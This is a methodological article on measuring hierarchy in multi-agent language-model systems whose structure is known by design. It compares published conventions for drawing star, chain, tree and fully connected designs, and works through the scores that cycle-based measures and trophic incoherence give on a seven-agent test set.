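# Testing hierarchy measures on multi-agent language-model systems whose structure is known by design

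## The question and the concepts it needs

A hierarchy measure assigns a number to a network according to how hierarchical the network is. Such measures come from the study of food webs, animal groups and organisations. They could also be applied to a newer kind of network, the multi-agent system, in which several language models work on a task together. Each model, with its own instructions and any tools it can use, is an agent, and each agent reads what some of the others write. Engineers often decide in advance which agents may write to which, but sometimes they leave this open and a pattern forms while the agents work.

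Suppose someone watches six agents that chose their own partners, draws the network of who wrote to whom, and computes a hierarchy score of 0.6. That score is hard to interpret. Most measures run from 0 to 1, and Zafeiris and Vicsek (2017), in *Why we live in hierarchies*, find the two ends clear enough, with a network in which everyone links to everyone scoring near 0 and a tree in which all links lead downwards scoring near 1. They concede that interpreting values in between is a matter of intuition, which differs from person to person.

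Two groups with different structures can get the same score on global reaching centrality (GRC), one of the measures in their book. GRC compares how many others the best-placed agent can reach, directly or through intermediaries, with how many everyone else can reach. If six agents form a line, each passing work to the next, they reach 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 others. Their shortfalls from the best-placed agent add up to 15, which the formula divides by 5 × 5 to give 0.6. If the six agents are instead a manager that writes to three workers and two agents that sit idle, the manager reaches three others and everyone else reaches nobody. The shortfalls again add up to 15, so the score is again 0.6. Even someone who knows that the score is a GRC cannot tell from it which of the two groups was measured.

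Researchers already describe hierarchy among agents, but they have no common measure of it. *Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks* (2026) reports a "proto-hierarchy" in roughly hour-long sessions of nine to twenty-five agents. Some agents attracted more imitators than others, and the difference persisted. The paper responds to the objection that its own rankings and follower counts produced the pattern by noting that the first signs came before any ranking existed. It leaves open how concentrated attention would become in a longer run. *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026) uses the volume of communication into and out of each type of agent to summarise a network that the agents formed themselves. Both papers study unequal standing, but their results cannot be put on one scale.

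Systems built to a known plan seem a natural place to learn what hierarchy scores mean. Star, chain and tree recur so often in practice that *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) treats them as the canonical organisations. In *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, Venkatesh and Cui (2026) run groups of 8 to 512 agents in these and other arrangements, using the software framework LangGraph to enforce who may write to whom. The experimenter knows the plan before the run starts, can hold the model and the task fixed, and can run the same plan again. If a planned chain scores 0.6, someone who finds a score of 0.6 in an unplanned group at least has something to compare it with.

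It takes care to change only the wiring between agents. *Corrupting Ties* (2026) puts five agents, all running the same model, into five arrangements. The fully connected group and the mesh decide by majority vote, while the star, the chain and the cycle leave the decision to one designated agent. A difference between the star and the mesh could therefore come from the wiring or from the decision rule.

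### Graph terms

A directed graph is a set of nodes and a set of ordered pairs of nodes. Here the nodes are agents and the pairs are links. The link A → B means that A's output goes to B, and it does not imply B → A. *Towards a Quantitative Theory of Digraph-Based Complexes* (Baldo, 2024), a thesis on brain networks, gives the standard definitions, which can be illustrated with three agents.

A *path* follows the arrows and visits no agent twice. If the links are A → B and B → C, then A → B → C is a path of length two. C is reachable from A, but A is not reachable from C.

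Adding C → A closes the path into a *cycle*, a route along the arrows that ends where it began. Adding A → C instead would also form a triangle, but not a cycle, because both routes from A end at C. A directed graph without cycles is an *acyclic graph*. It always has at least one agent that receives from nobody and at least one that sends to nobody (A and C in this example), so it is natural to speak of a top and a bottom.

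A *reciprocal link* is the pair A → B and B → A. Under Baldo's definitions, this pair is a cycle of length two, so a single reply from a worker to its manager is enough to make an agent system's graph cyclic.

A *strongly connected component* is a set of agents, as large as possible, in which each can reach every other. If A and B have a reciprocal link and B also links to C, then A and B form one component and C forms another, because C cannot reach A or B. In the cycle A → B → C → A, all three agents form one component. In an acyclic graph, every agent is its own component.

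*Hierarchy and ranking in pairwise sports contests* (2025) measures hierarchy with GRC and also with the share of links that lie on no cycle. The six-agent line and the manager with three workers and two idle colleagues, which tied at 0.6 on GRC, also tie on this second measure. Both score 1, the maximum, because neither contains a cycle.

### Kinds of hierarchy

The word "hierarchy" has several meanings. Zafeiris and Vicsek start from dominance, which is the extent to which one unit can influence another's behaviour. They then distinguish three types of hierarchy.

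An *order hierarchy* is a ranking by the value of some feature, such as agents ranked by their accuracy on a test, regardless of who talks to whom. In a *nested hierarchy*, larger units contain smaller ones, as when a simulated software company contains a design team and a testing team, each with several agents. In a *flow hierarchy*, instructions or information pass along directed links from higher levels to lower ones.

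Zafeiris and Vicsek concentrate on flow hierarchy, partly because the other types convert into it. Linking each member of a ranking to the next produces a chain, and treating each container as a node turns containment into a set of links. Converting a ranking loses the size of the gaps between its members. Three agents with accuracies of 90, 89 and 20 per cent produce the same chain as three with 90, 50 and 20.

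Studies of agents mostly concern flow hierarchy, because their links represent who receives whose output. *From Cooperation to Hierarchy* (Mao and Tino, 2026) defines hierarchy as the directionality of information flow, though its agents are simulated foragers and not language models. By this definition, a system is more hierarchical when influence runs mainly from higher levels to lower ones, and less so when interactions are largely reciprocal.

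Knowing which member of each pair dominates the other does not settle how hierarchical the whole system is. Zafeiris and Vicsek illustrate this in their book with rock-paper-scissors, and deliberately leave open how hierarchical the game is. Rock beats scissors, scissors beat paper and paper beats rock, so every pair has a clear winner, and the graph of the game is a cycle of three. Some people would call it fully hierarchical because every relation is one of dominance, while others would say it has no hierarchy because none of the three leads.

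### Three structures in one system

"The structure" of a running system can mean at least three things. Take a manager M with two workers, W1 and W2.

The configuration lets M write to both workers and lets both write back. The *declared graph*, meaning the agents and permitted links in the system's configuration, therefore has four links. In one run, M sends a task to each worker, and only W1 answers. The *message graph*, the network of messages in the log, therefore has three links. Suppose also that W1 disregards its task and writes its own plan, M copies that plan into its instructions for W2, and W2 carries them out. The *influence graph*, the network of effects that agents' outputs have on other agents' outputs, is then a chain from W1 to M to W2, with a worker at its head.

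| Graph | Links | Strongly connected components | Share of links on no cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared | M → W1, W1 → M, M → W2, W2 → M | {M, W1, W2} | 0 |
| Message | M → W1, W1 → M, M → W2 | {M, W1}, {W2} | 1/3 |
| Influence | W1 → M, M → W2 | {W1}, {M}, {W2} | 1 |

The same measure, applied to the same run of the same system, gives 0, 1/3 or 1 depending on which graph is used. A score for the system therefore has a definite meaning only when the graph is specified.

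The graphs also differ in how hard they are to obtain. Anyone with the configuration can read off the declared graph. The message graph requires a log and a decision about what counts as a message. For example, *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) increases a link's weight whenever one agent nominates another to speak next or mentions it. The influence graph is the hardest to obtain because it can rarely be determined from logs alone. The direct method is to change one agent's output and see which agents' later outputs change.

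Neuroscientists draw similar distinctions, as Baldo explains. Structural connectivity is the brain's anatomical wiring, functional connectivity is statistical association between regions, and effective connectivity is causal influence. Functional connectivity has only a loose match in agent systems, because a log records transmissions rather than correlations, but wiring and causal influence differ in both fields.

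These differences appear in published systems. *Topology Matters* (2025) defines its chain, star and tree as directed graphs, but communication in its experiments runs both ways. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026) notes that a sparse star may still expose the global state to every agent in a shared environment, so its experiments let agents communicate only with direct neighbours. *GEMMAS* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses two matrices for one system, one for which agents can exchange information and one for the time-ordered dependencies among their outputs.

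A message can also reach an agent and have no visible effect on what the agent writes. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which agents build a file-transfer tool. The reviewer asks for support for interrupted transfers and a check for incomplete files. The tester has access to this feedback but writes tests for an unrelated function that squares numbers, and those tests pass the next review.

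### Calibration and ground truth

To calibrate a measure is to establish what its values mean by applying it to cases with known properties. To calibrate a thermometer, one puts it in melting ice, at 0 °C, and in water boiling at sea level, at 100 °C. If it reads 2 °C in the ice and 98 °C in the boiling water, the owner knows to subtract 2 degrees at the first point and add 2 at the second.

This works because the temperature of melting ice is known independently of the thermometer being tested, and because temperature is what the thermometer is meant to measure. A property of a test case that is known independently of the measure under test is called *ground truth*.

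A designed agent system's configuration is independent of any hierarchy score because it exists before anyone computes one. It is much less clear whether the configuration also supplies the right kind of known property. The designer of a five-agent chain knows that it has four links and which way they point, but the configuration does not specify an amount of hierarchy. Zafeiris and Vicsek ask whether a layered network is more hierarchical than a star, and answer that it depends on the context and the function.

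For some purposes the declared graph is good ground truth. Liu and colleagues sort systems into four classes (layered, centralised, decentralised and shared message pool), take the correct class from the graph declared in the framework, and test whether their software can recover it from the record of a run. The configuration establishes which class the designer chose, but it may not establish how hierarchical the resulting system is. Before scoring any measure, we therefore have to ask whether the amount of hierarchy is known or only the connections between agents.

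A middle position is that designs fix the ends of the scale, and perhaps a rough order, but not the distances between scores. Similarly, two fixed points on a thermometer don't settle the temperatures between them until someone shows that the liquid rises evenly. For GRC, Zafeiris and Vicsek give averages over 1,000 graphs of 0.997 for trees, 0.127 for scale-free networks (in which a few nodes hold very many links) and 0.058 for random graphs. A score of 0.6 falls in the wide gap between the averages for trees and scale-free networks.

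### The direct evidence so far

No published study appears to have applied several hierarchy measures to language-model systems of known design. The closest studies measure other properties of such systems or hierarchy in other systems.

*Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) comes closest in method. It uses the wiring of a chain, a star and a mesh to make predictions, which it compares with 100 trials. The predictions are based on the eigenvalues of a matrix that adds up how often a signal starting at one agent would visit each of the others, discounted for distance. The largest eigenvalue is 1 for the chain and 10 for both the star and the mesh, so it cannot distinguish a group with a hub from a group of peers, a distinction one would want a hierarchy measure to make. The chain also has twelve agents and the mesh only four, so differences between their runs may not come from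 the wiring alone.

Venkatesh and Cui cover the widest range of designs, but they measure how unevenly agents share the work, which is closer to an order hierarchy than to a flow hierarchy. Their Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all agents contribute equally, rises from 0.20 with 8 agents to 0.39 with 512. Most hierarchy measures would put a tree far above a fully connected group, but a measure of unevenness could rank them the other way round. Already active claims attract further activity more strongly in the fully connected groups than in the trees and chains, and across conditions this tendency correlates at 0.97 with the share of effort that the top tenth of agents contribute.

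Lee and colleagues measure efficiency by scoring how varied the agents' contributions are and what share of reasoning paths is unnecessary. *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (2025) studies how agents reach consensus on predefined networks, including a fully connected network and a lattice.

The studies that use actual hierarchy measures do not involve language models. Mao and Tino track one measure, trophic incoherence, as their simulated foragers sort themselves into speakers and listeners. The study of sports contests compares several measures on networks that nobody designed in advance.

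## What chain, star, tree, layered and fully connected mean as graphs

A hierarchy measure requires a list of links, which the name of a design doesn't provide. "A star of seven agents" has one agent in the middle and six around it, but the name doesn't specify which way the links point, whether the six may answer, or whether an agent that collects the results counts as an eighth member. Studies of language-model agents differ on these points, so the "stars" tested in two papers may be different graphs.

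### What a link stands for

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Topological Structure Learning Should Be A Research Priority for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, draw a link from one agent to another when the second receives the first one's output as part of its input. *Topology Matters*, which measures how private data leak between agents, draws the link when the second agent observes the first one's output. The two definitions agree as long as the software pastes each message into the receiver's prompt. If agents must fetch their own messages, some messages may never be read, so a graph of who sends to whom can differ from a graph of who reads whose messages.

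A link that means "instructs" can run in the opposite direction to one that means "sends to". Suppose a writer sends a draft to a reviewer, who tells the writer what to change. A graph of who sends to whom has a link in each direction, while a graph of who instructs whom has only the link from reviewer to writer. The first graph therefore doesn't show which of the two directs the other.

A link may also represent the passing of a turn instead of text. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* defines the links in graph-based frameworks such as LangGraph as permitted flows of control or of data. Control determines which agent runs next, and data is what that agent can read. If a hub gives each of six workers a task and the software runs the workers one at a time, the links for text form a star, but the links for turns form a chain from the hub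 through the workers in order.

MacNet, the system in *Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Qian, Xie and colleagues, 2024), places agents on the links as well as on the nodes. Each node is an "actor" that produces work, such as code, and each link is a "critic" that gives instructions. For a link A → B, A sends its work to the critic and gets suggestions back. The critic then prompts B for an improved version, which B supplies. Each pair can go back and forth up to three times, and only the finished version is passed on through the network.

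In MacNet, A → B means that B revises A's work on instructions from a critic, not from A. The critics have a lot of influence, since actors carry out 93 per cent of suggested changes, but the critics are not nodes in the graph. The conversations on each link run both ways, so a log of MacNet's messages contains reciprocal links even though the designed graph has no cycles.

The critics also make it harder to say how many agents a design has. A chain of seven nodes has 13 agents, seven actors and six critics, while a fully connected network of seven nodes has 21 critics, one for each link, and therefore 28 agents. At 64 nodes, the largest size that Qian and colleagues ran, the chain has 127 agents and the fully connected network 2,080. In their main comparison, which uses about four nodes, the fully connected network has an average quality of 0.632 and the chain 0.608. Either the wiring or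 the additional agents could explain that difference. *G-Memory* (2025), which runs MacNet to test a memory system, uses five agents "in addition to the edge agents", its name for the critics.

### Which way a link points

Stars that look the same without arrowheads can have work flowing in opposite directions. Qian and colleagues treat the star as a very wide tree, in which work branches out from the hub. In *ChemHTS*, a study of chemistry agents by Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025), the outer agents tackle the problem first and pass their answers to the central agent, which decides. The star in *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* also has workers that report to a judge.

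Li and colleagues describe the tree from the top down, with a manager at the root that supervises the agents below and finally receives their results. The root decides the final answer in both their star and their tree, but the links point towards it in the star and, if they stand for supervision, away from it in the tree.

The direction of the links also affects how well the agents perform. When Qian and colleagues reversed the links in their asymmetric designs, the versions that fan out did substantially better than those in which many agents feed into a few. They attribute this to the difficulty one agent has in combining several pieces of work into a coherent whole. Some hierarchy measures also give a star and its reversal different scores.

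A star whose links point outwards from a hub to six workers produces six results, which then have to be combined into one. MacNet automatically adds a final agent whenever a design has more than one end, so this star becomes a layered 1-6-1 network of hub, workers and collector. Li and colleagues add a final agent to every structure they run, and it reads the outputs of all the others. Their chain of seven agents therefore becomes a graph of eight, with seven additional links into the final agent.

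### Whether replies are links

*Topology Matters* lists nearly every link in both directions, including those in its chain, star and tree. The exception is the "star-ring", a star whose outer agents also form a ring. The paper lists the ring's links in one direction only, even though messages in the experiments run both ways.

*Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* treats replies differently when it describes tools such as Claude Code, which hand parts of a programming job to sub-agents. It describes communication in these tools as limited to delegation and return, and calls this structure a rooted tree. It doesn't count the returns as links of the tree.

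Depending on these conventions, one hub and six workers can become any of the following graphs:

| How the star is drawn | Agents | Links | Receive from nobody | Send to nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub instructs workers | 7 | 6 | Hub | Six workers |
| Workers report to hub | 7 | 6 | Six workers | Hub |
| All links two-way, as in *Topology Matters* | 7 | 12 | None | None |
| Outward with a collector, as in Qian and colleagues, leaving out critics | 8 | 12 | Hub | Collector |
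| Inward with a final reader, as in Li and colleagues | 8 | 13 | Six workers | Final reader |

A tree with two-way links also has no marked root, and in small groups this can make two designs identical. If a binary tree of four agents fills up level by level, the root has two children and one of them has a child. With two-way links, these four agents form a line, which is the same graph as the chain. *Topology Matters* reports results for the two designs separately. With Llama-3.1-70B, and the attacker and its target at opposite ends of the line, 4.8 per cent of the private items leaked in the chain and 9.9 per cent in the tree. Either the difference is noise that remains after three repetitions of each setting, or the experimenters laid out the tree in some other way.

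Whether a fully connected graph describes a ranking or a group of equals depends on whether agents can reply to each other. In *Topology Matters*, every agent links to every other, which would give 42 links among seven agents, one in each direction for every pair. Qian and colleagues put the agents in order and let each one pass its work only to those after it. The first agent reads nobody's work, and the seventh reads the work of all six before it and sends to nobody. Every pair still has a link, but there are only 21 links and no cycles, so the graph is more like a chain with all possible shortcuts than a group in which everyone talks to everyone.

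Li and colleagues also order the agents in their fully connected group. They run a two-way version too, which they call "debate", where each agent reads what all the others wrote in the previous round. They report the same score for all six structures when only two agents take part. With two agents, a chain, a star and an ordered fully connected group each reduce to a single link, but a debate has one link in each direction.

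Qian and colleagues prefer acyclic designs because information cannot flow back, so the system needs no special rule for breaking loops. *AnyMAC* (2025) objects that this restriction prevents a system from consulting the same agent repeatedly. The restriction also limits tests of hierarchy measures, because testing a measure only on MacNet's six designs doesn't show how it handles a cycle.

### Shared message stores

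Agents can also communicate indirectly, by writing to a store that others read. A single paper can then describe the same architecture with several different graphs. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* covers Concordia, a framework for social simulations in which a "Game Master" receives every action and reports back what happened. The paper defines frameworks of this type as having no direct links between agents. It also calls their layout a fixed star around the Game Master, and in one results table it simulates them with a fully connected graph. For seven agents, the first description gives no links, the second gives 14 directed links with the Game Master as an eighth node, and the third gives 42 directed links without the Game Master.

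Whether to treat the store as an agent depends on what it does to the messages. Concordia's Game Master uses a language model to interpret each action and decide its outcome, so it can introduce content that no agent wrote, and it makes sense to count it as an agent. The same paper builds a stripped-down version in which ordinary code applies each valid action. That store adds no judgement, so it is more natural to replace it with links from whoever writes an entry to whoever reads it. Leaving the store out shows direct messages correctly but hides every route by which the agents affect one another.

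If every agent can read everything in a shared store, replacing the store with links connects every agent to every other. A star of seven agents with two-way links has 12 links in its configuration. If its hub posts each worker's report on a common board, every worker can read every other worker's report, and the graph of who can read whom has all 42 possible links. Any other design with such a board would be equally dense, which is why the paper's experiments restrict agents to communicating with their direct neighbours.

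### Several rounds

Most systems run for more than one round, and a graph can represent these rounds in several ways. *Topology Matters* uses one fixed graph for up to ten rounds, with all agents updating their answers at the same time. *ST-EVO* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate graph for each round because its system changes the connections between agents as the work proceeds. It derives an execution order from each graph so that every agent runs after the agents whose output it needs, which is possible only if the graph has no cycle.

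Each round can be acyclic even when the run as a whole is not. If A sends to B in the first round and B sends to A in the second, each round has a single one-way link. Merging the rounds makes the link reciprocal, so it no longer has a single direction. Scoring each round separately preserves the direction but gives a series of scores instead of one.

Another option is to draw a new copy of every agent for each round, so that "A in round 1" and "A in round 2" are different nodes. A six-agent chain from *Topology Matters*, run for the full ten rounds, becomes a graph of 66 nodes, counting the agents' initial answers, with 100 links between different agents. All links run forward in time, so no design has a cycle, not even the fully connected one with links both ways. This keeps the order of events, but it means cycles can't be used to tell designs apart.

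*AnyMAC* replaces the graph with a sequence and chooses the next agent at each step. If the sequence is A, B, A, a researcher could draw it as a chain of three steps or as a reciprocal link between two agents.

### Conflicting labels for frameworks

It might seem simpler to take a well-known framework and look up its type. The literature does not agree on the types:

| Framework | Labels |
|---|---|
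| MetaGPT | Chain (Yang and colleagues; Wu and colleagues); shared message pool (Liu and colleagues) |
| AutoGen | Tree (Yang and colleagues); star, and also general graph (Wu and colleagues) |
| GPTSwarm | Fully connected (Yang and colleagues); general graph (Wu and colleagues) |
| AgentVerse | Chained or hierarchical, but in effect a star (Qian and colleagues) |
| MacNet | No central agent (*G-Memory*); six designs, including a star (Qian and colleagues) |

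Some of these labels may describe different aspects of the same system. MetaGPT, for example, gives its agents roles from a software company. "Chain" describes the order in which the agents work, and "shared message pool" describes where they post their output. For seven agents, the chain gives a graph with six links, while the message pool gives one with as many as 42.

AutoGen, by contrast, does not determine a graph. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* places it among the frameworks whose agents decide during the run who takes over from whom, so a label such as "tree" or "star" can at best describe a typical application. MacNet builds whichever of its designs the user selects, and *G-Memory* used a random design. Identifying a system's graph therefore requires the configuration that was run, not just the framework's name.

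### The seven-agent test set

The six graphs below are useful for comparing measures because their links are not in dispute. Each has seven agents, numbered 1 to 7, which is just enough to fill a binary tree of three levels. Every link points from the agent that gives an instruction to the agent that receives it, following the idea of flow hierarchy.

| Design | Links | Number of links | Agents that receive from nobody | Agents that send to nobody | Longest path |
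|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 1→2, 2→3, 3→4, 4→5, 5→6, 6→7 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Star | 1→2, 1→3, 1→4, 1→5, 1→6, 1→7 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Binary tree (1-2-4) | 1→2, 1→3, 2→4, 2→5, 3→6, 3→7 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Layered (2-3-2) | 1 and 2 each to 3, 4 and 5; 3, 4 and 5 each to 6 and 7 | 12 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Fully connected acyclic | Each agent to every agent with a higher number | 21 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Fully connected reciprocal | Each agent to every other agent | 42 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

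The chain, the star and the tree have equal numbers of agents and links, so a measure that gives them different scores must depend on how the links are arranged. The chain and the fully connected acyclic graph put the agents in the same order and differ only in whether each agent instructs just the next one or every agent below it. The two fully connected graphs link the same pairs of agents, but only the acyclic one has a top and a bottom.

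The set leaves out replies, collectors, critics and shared stores so a researcher can add them one at a time and see how each affects a score. It also makes published designs easier to compare. A seven-agent chain built like the one in *Topology Matters* is the chain above plus six backward links. Li and colleagues' star reverses the links of the star above and adds a final agent that reads from all seven.

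For some designs, we have to judge which way the links point. Li and colleagues describe a chain in which the first agent turns the user's request into a new instruction for the next agent, which fits the convention well. MacNet's fully connected design has the same 21 links between actors as the acyclic graph above, but its instructions come from the critics. Treating its earlier actors as superiors of the later ones assumes that whoever writes first is in charge, although a later actor can rewrite what it receives.

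## Measures of one-way order: cycles and levels

A design's links run consistently one way if the agents can be listed so that every link points from an earlier agent to a later one. Such a list exists exactly when the graph has no cycles, because a route that returns to its start has to go back up the list somewhere. Several hierarchy measures therefore count how much of a network lies on cycles. Trophic incoherence instead gives each agent a level and measures how well the links fit the levels.

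### Four measures based on cycles

David Krackhardt proposed one of the first hierarchy measures in 1994, with companies in mind. In a hierarchical company, orders can travel from top to bottom through a chain of command, but they cannot travel back up. Czégel and Palla (2018), in *Random walk hierarchy measure*, give his formula as

Krackhardt's hierarchy = A / C

where C is the number of pairs of agents with a path in at least one direction, and A is the number of pairs with a path in one direction only. In the seven-agent star, the hub can reach each of the six workers and no worker can reach anyone. C and A are both 6, so the score is 1. The 15 pairs of workers enter neither count.

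Flow hierarchy, which Luo and Magee introduced in 2011, counts links instead of pairs:

Flow hierarchy = links on no cycle / all links

One way to compute it, described by Zafeiris and Vicsek, is to list every cycle and mark its links. The list soon gets long, since the fully connected reciprocal design has 2,365 cycles with only seven agents. Finding the strongly connected components is quicker, because a link lies on a cycle exactly when both of its agents belong to the same component.

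*On the origins of Hierarchy in Complex Networks* (Corominas-Murtra, Goñi and colleagues, 2013) adds two more measures. *Orderability* applies the same idea to agents. It is the fraction of agents that are not on any cycle.

*Feedforwardness* also depends on where the cycles are. To compute it, one shrinks each strongly connected component to a single node and counts the agents in it. For every path that starts at the top of the shrunken graph, one divides the number of nodes on the path by the number of agents they stand for. Feedforwardness is the average of these ratios. A large component lowers the ratio of every path through it, and more paths run through a component near the top.

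If the third agent in the seven-agent chain also instructs the first, the first three agents form a loop and feedforwardness is 0.62. If the seventh agent instructs the fifth instead, the loop is at the bottom of the chain and feedforwardness is 0.93. The other measures have the same values in both cases, with Krackhardt's hierarchy at 0.86 and flow hierarchy and orderability both at 0.57. Corominas-Murtra and colleagues find a similar pattern in gene regulatory networks. Few genes lie on cycles, so orderability is high, but feedforwardness varies with the size of the cyclic groups near the top.

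The four measures can give very different results for the same graph. For example, six agents might work in three pairs, where the members of each pair instruct each other and one member of each pair instructs one member of the next.

| Measure | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Krackhardt's hierarchy | 12 one-way pairs out of 15 connected pairs | 0.80 |
| Feedforwardness | Each path has half as many nodes as agents | 0.50 |
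| Flow hierarchy | 2 links on no cycle out of 8 | 0.25 |
| Orderability | 0 agents on no cycle out of 6 | 0 |

Krackhardt's hierarchy is high because most pairs of agents belong to different teams, and the order of the teams is clear. Orderability is 0 because every agent has a partner that can reply to it. Both numbers are correct, but a reader who saw only "hierarchy: 0.8" would imagine a very different group from a reader who saw only "hierarchy: 0".

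### Scores for the six designs

The disagreement disappears on the seven-agent test set. The table shows the scores from the published formulas and the counts used to compute them. The last column is trophic incoherence, where 0 is the most hierarchical value.

| Design | Krackhardt's hierarchy | Flow hierarchy | Orderability | Feedforwardness | Trophic incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 21/21 = 1 | 6/6 = 1 | 7/7 = 1 | 1 | 0 |
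| Star | 6/6 = 1 | 6/6 = 1 | 7/7 = 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Binary tree | 10/10 = 1 | 6/6 = 1 | 7/7 = 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Layered (2-3-2) | 16/16 = 1 | 12/12 = 1 | 7/7 = 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fully connected acyclic | 21/21 = 1 | 21/21 = 1 | 7/7 = 1 | 1 | 0.24 |
| Fully connected reciprocal | 0/21 = 0 | 0/42 = 0 | 0/7 = 0 | 0 | 1 |

Every acyclic graph with at least one link scores 1 on the four cycle-based measures, however many links it has. If two agents could each reach the other, the two paths together would contain a cycle, so every connected pair in an acyclic graph is one-way and A equals C. Flow hierarchy and orderability are also 1 because no link or agent lies on a cycle. Feedforwardness is 1 because no component contains more than one agent, so each path has as many nodes as agents. The fully connected acyclic design has 21 links and still scores 1, because every link points from a lower-numbered agent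 to a higher-numbered one, and such links cannot form a cycle.

In the fully connected reciprocal design, every pair of agents has a path both ways and every link forms a cycle with its opposite, so Krackhardt's hierarchy, flow hierarchy and orderability are all 0. Feedforwardness is an average over paths, but here all seven agents merge into one node and leave no path to average over, so Corominas-Murtra and colleagues set the value to 0 by convention.

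A design can also score 0 even if no agent replies to the one that instructs it. If seven agents form a ring and each instructs only the next, all four cycle-based measures give 0. Nartallo-Kaluarachchi, Asllani and colleagues (2024), in *Broken detailed balance and entropy production in directed networks*, call the unreciprocated share of links "irreciprocity". The ring's irreciprocity is 1, the maximum. They classify irreciprocity as a local measure because it is calculated from one pair of nodes at a time, so it cannot distinguish a loop from a network with an overall direction.

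Removing one link from the ring turns it into a chain, and all four scores jump from 0 to 1. Czégel and Palla think a good measure should change this way, because a ring has no hierarchy and a chain does. The jump also makes the scores fragile when they are computed from a message log, where one missing link could make a ring look like a chain.

Whether a published design scores 0 or 1 can depend entirely on how its authors draw replies. MacNet's acyclic designs score 1 on all four measures, while the two-way chain, star and tree in *Topology Matters* score 0.

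### Trophic incoherence

Ecologists give each species in a food web a trophic level, its position in the flow of energy from plants to top predators. *How directed is a directed network?* (MacKay, Johnson and Sansom, 2020) extends the idea to any directed network. For agents, numbering the levels from the top down is convenient, so that a perfect link goes from level *n* to level *n* + 1.

The calculation has three steps:

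1. For each agent, subtract the number of outgoing links from the number of incoming links. The result is the agent's imbalance, v. It is negative for an agent that mostly gives instructions.
2. Find levels h such that, for each agent, the differences between its own level and the levels at the other ends of its links add up to its imbalance. In matrix form this is Λh = v, where Λ has each agent's total number of links on its diagonal and minus the number of links between each pair of agents elsewhere.
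3. For every link from m to n, compute the squared misfit (h_n − h_m − 1)². The average over all links is the trophic incoherence, F₀.

The equations in the second step determine the differences between levels but not the starting point, so one can put any agent at level 0. MacKay and colleagues prove that these levels minimize the average misfit, so F₀ measures how badly the links fit the best possible set of levels.

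F₀ cannot exceed 1, because putting every agent on the same level gives each link a misfit of (0 − 1)² = 1, and the best levels cannot give a worse fit than that. F₀ is 0 only when every link drops exactly one level. This happens in the chain with seven levels, in the star with two, and in the tree and the layered network with three each. In the fully connected reciprocal design, every agent has six links in and six out, so all imbalances are 0, all the agents end up on one level, and F₀ is 1.

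Three agents are enough to produce an intermediate score. If A instructs B and C, and B also instructs C, the imbalances of A, B and C are −2, 0 and 2, and their levels are −2/3, 0 and 2/3. The links A → B and B → C each span 2/3 of a level, which is 1/3 less than the target of one level, while A → C spans 4/3, which is 1/3 more. Each squared misfit is 1/9, so F₀ is 1/9.

### Why the fully connected acyclic design scores 0.24

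The same method works for N agents in which each agent instructs everyone after it. Agent k receives from k − 1 agents and sends to N − k, so its imbalance is 2k − N − 1. It has exactly one link with each of the other N − 1 agents. The equation for its level is therefore

(N − 1)h_k − (sum of the other levels) = 2k − N − 1

We are free to shift the levels so that they add up to 0, in which case the other levels add up to −h_k. The left side becomes N × h_k, and so

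h_k = (2k − N − 1)/N

Agents next to each other in the order are thus 2/N of a level apart.

The average level drop along a link equals 1 − F₀. MacKay and colleagues prove this by multiplying all the levels by some number α. The average misfit is then α² × (average squared drop) − 2α × (average drop) + 1. Since the original levels minimize the misfit, this expression must be smallest at α = 1, which is possible only if the average squared drop equals the average drop. At α = 1, the expression is therefore 1 minus the average drop, and this is F₀.

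Over all N(N − 1)/2 links, the average distance between the two agents in the order is (N + 1)/3 places. Each place is worth 2/N of a level, so the average drop is 2(N + 1)/(3N). This gives

F₀ = 1 − 2(N + 1)/(3N) = (N − 2)/(3N)

The formula gives 1/9 for three agents, as found above, and 5/21 (about 0.24) for seven. It approaches 1/3 as the number of agents grows.

The individual links show where the misfit comes from:

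| Places apart | Number of links | Level drop | Squared misfit per link | Total misfit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 3.06 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.86 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 3 | 1.14 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 2 | 1.43 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 1 | 1.71 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The totals add up to 5, and dividing by 21 links gives 0.24. In a plain chain, agents 1 and 7 are six levels apart. But each shortcut, such as the direct link from 1 to 7, fits perfectly only if the two agents it joins are one level apart. The best compromise places the whole order within 1.71 levels. Most of the misfit then comes from the six links between neighbours, which would fit perfectly without the shortcuts.

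If the first agent in the seven-agent chain also instructs the last, F₀ rises from 0 to 25/49, or 0.51. This single shortcut gives more than twice the score of the fully connected acyclic design, which has fifteen. Neighbours end up 2/7 of a level apart in both designs, but the fully connected one also has links of middling length that fit well and bring down the average. A pipeline could easily contain a shortcut from first to last, for example if the agent that receives the user's request passes it both to the next agent and to the one that writes the final answer. For comparison, MacKay and colleagues report 0.08 for the food web of the Ythan estuary, 0.51 for a network of book translations between languages and 0.63 for trade between industries in the United States.

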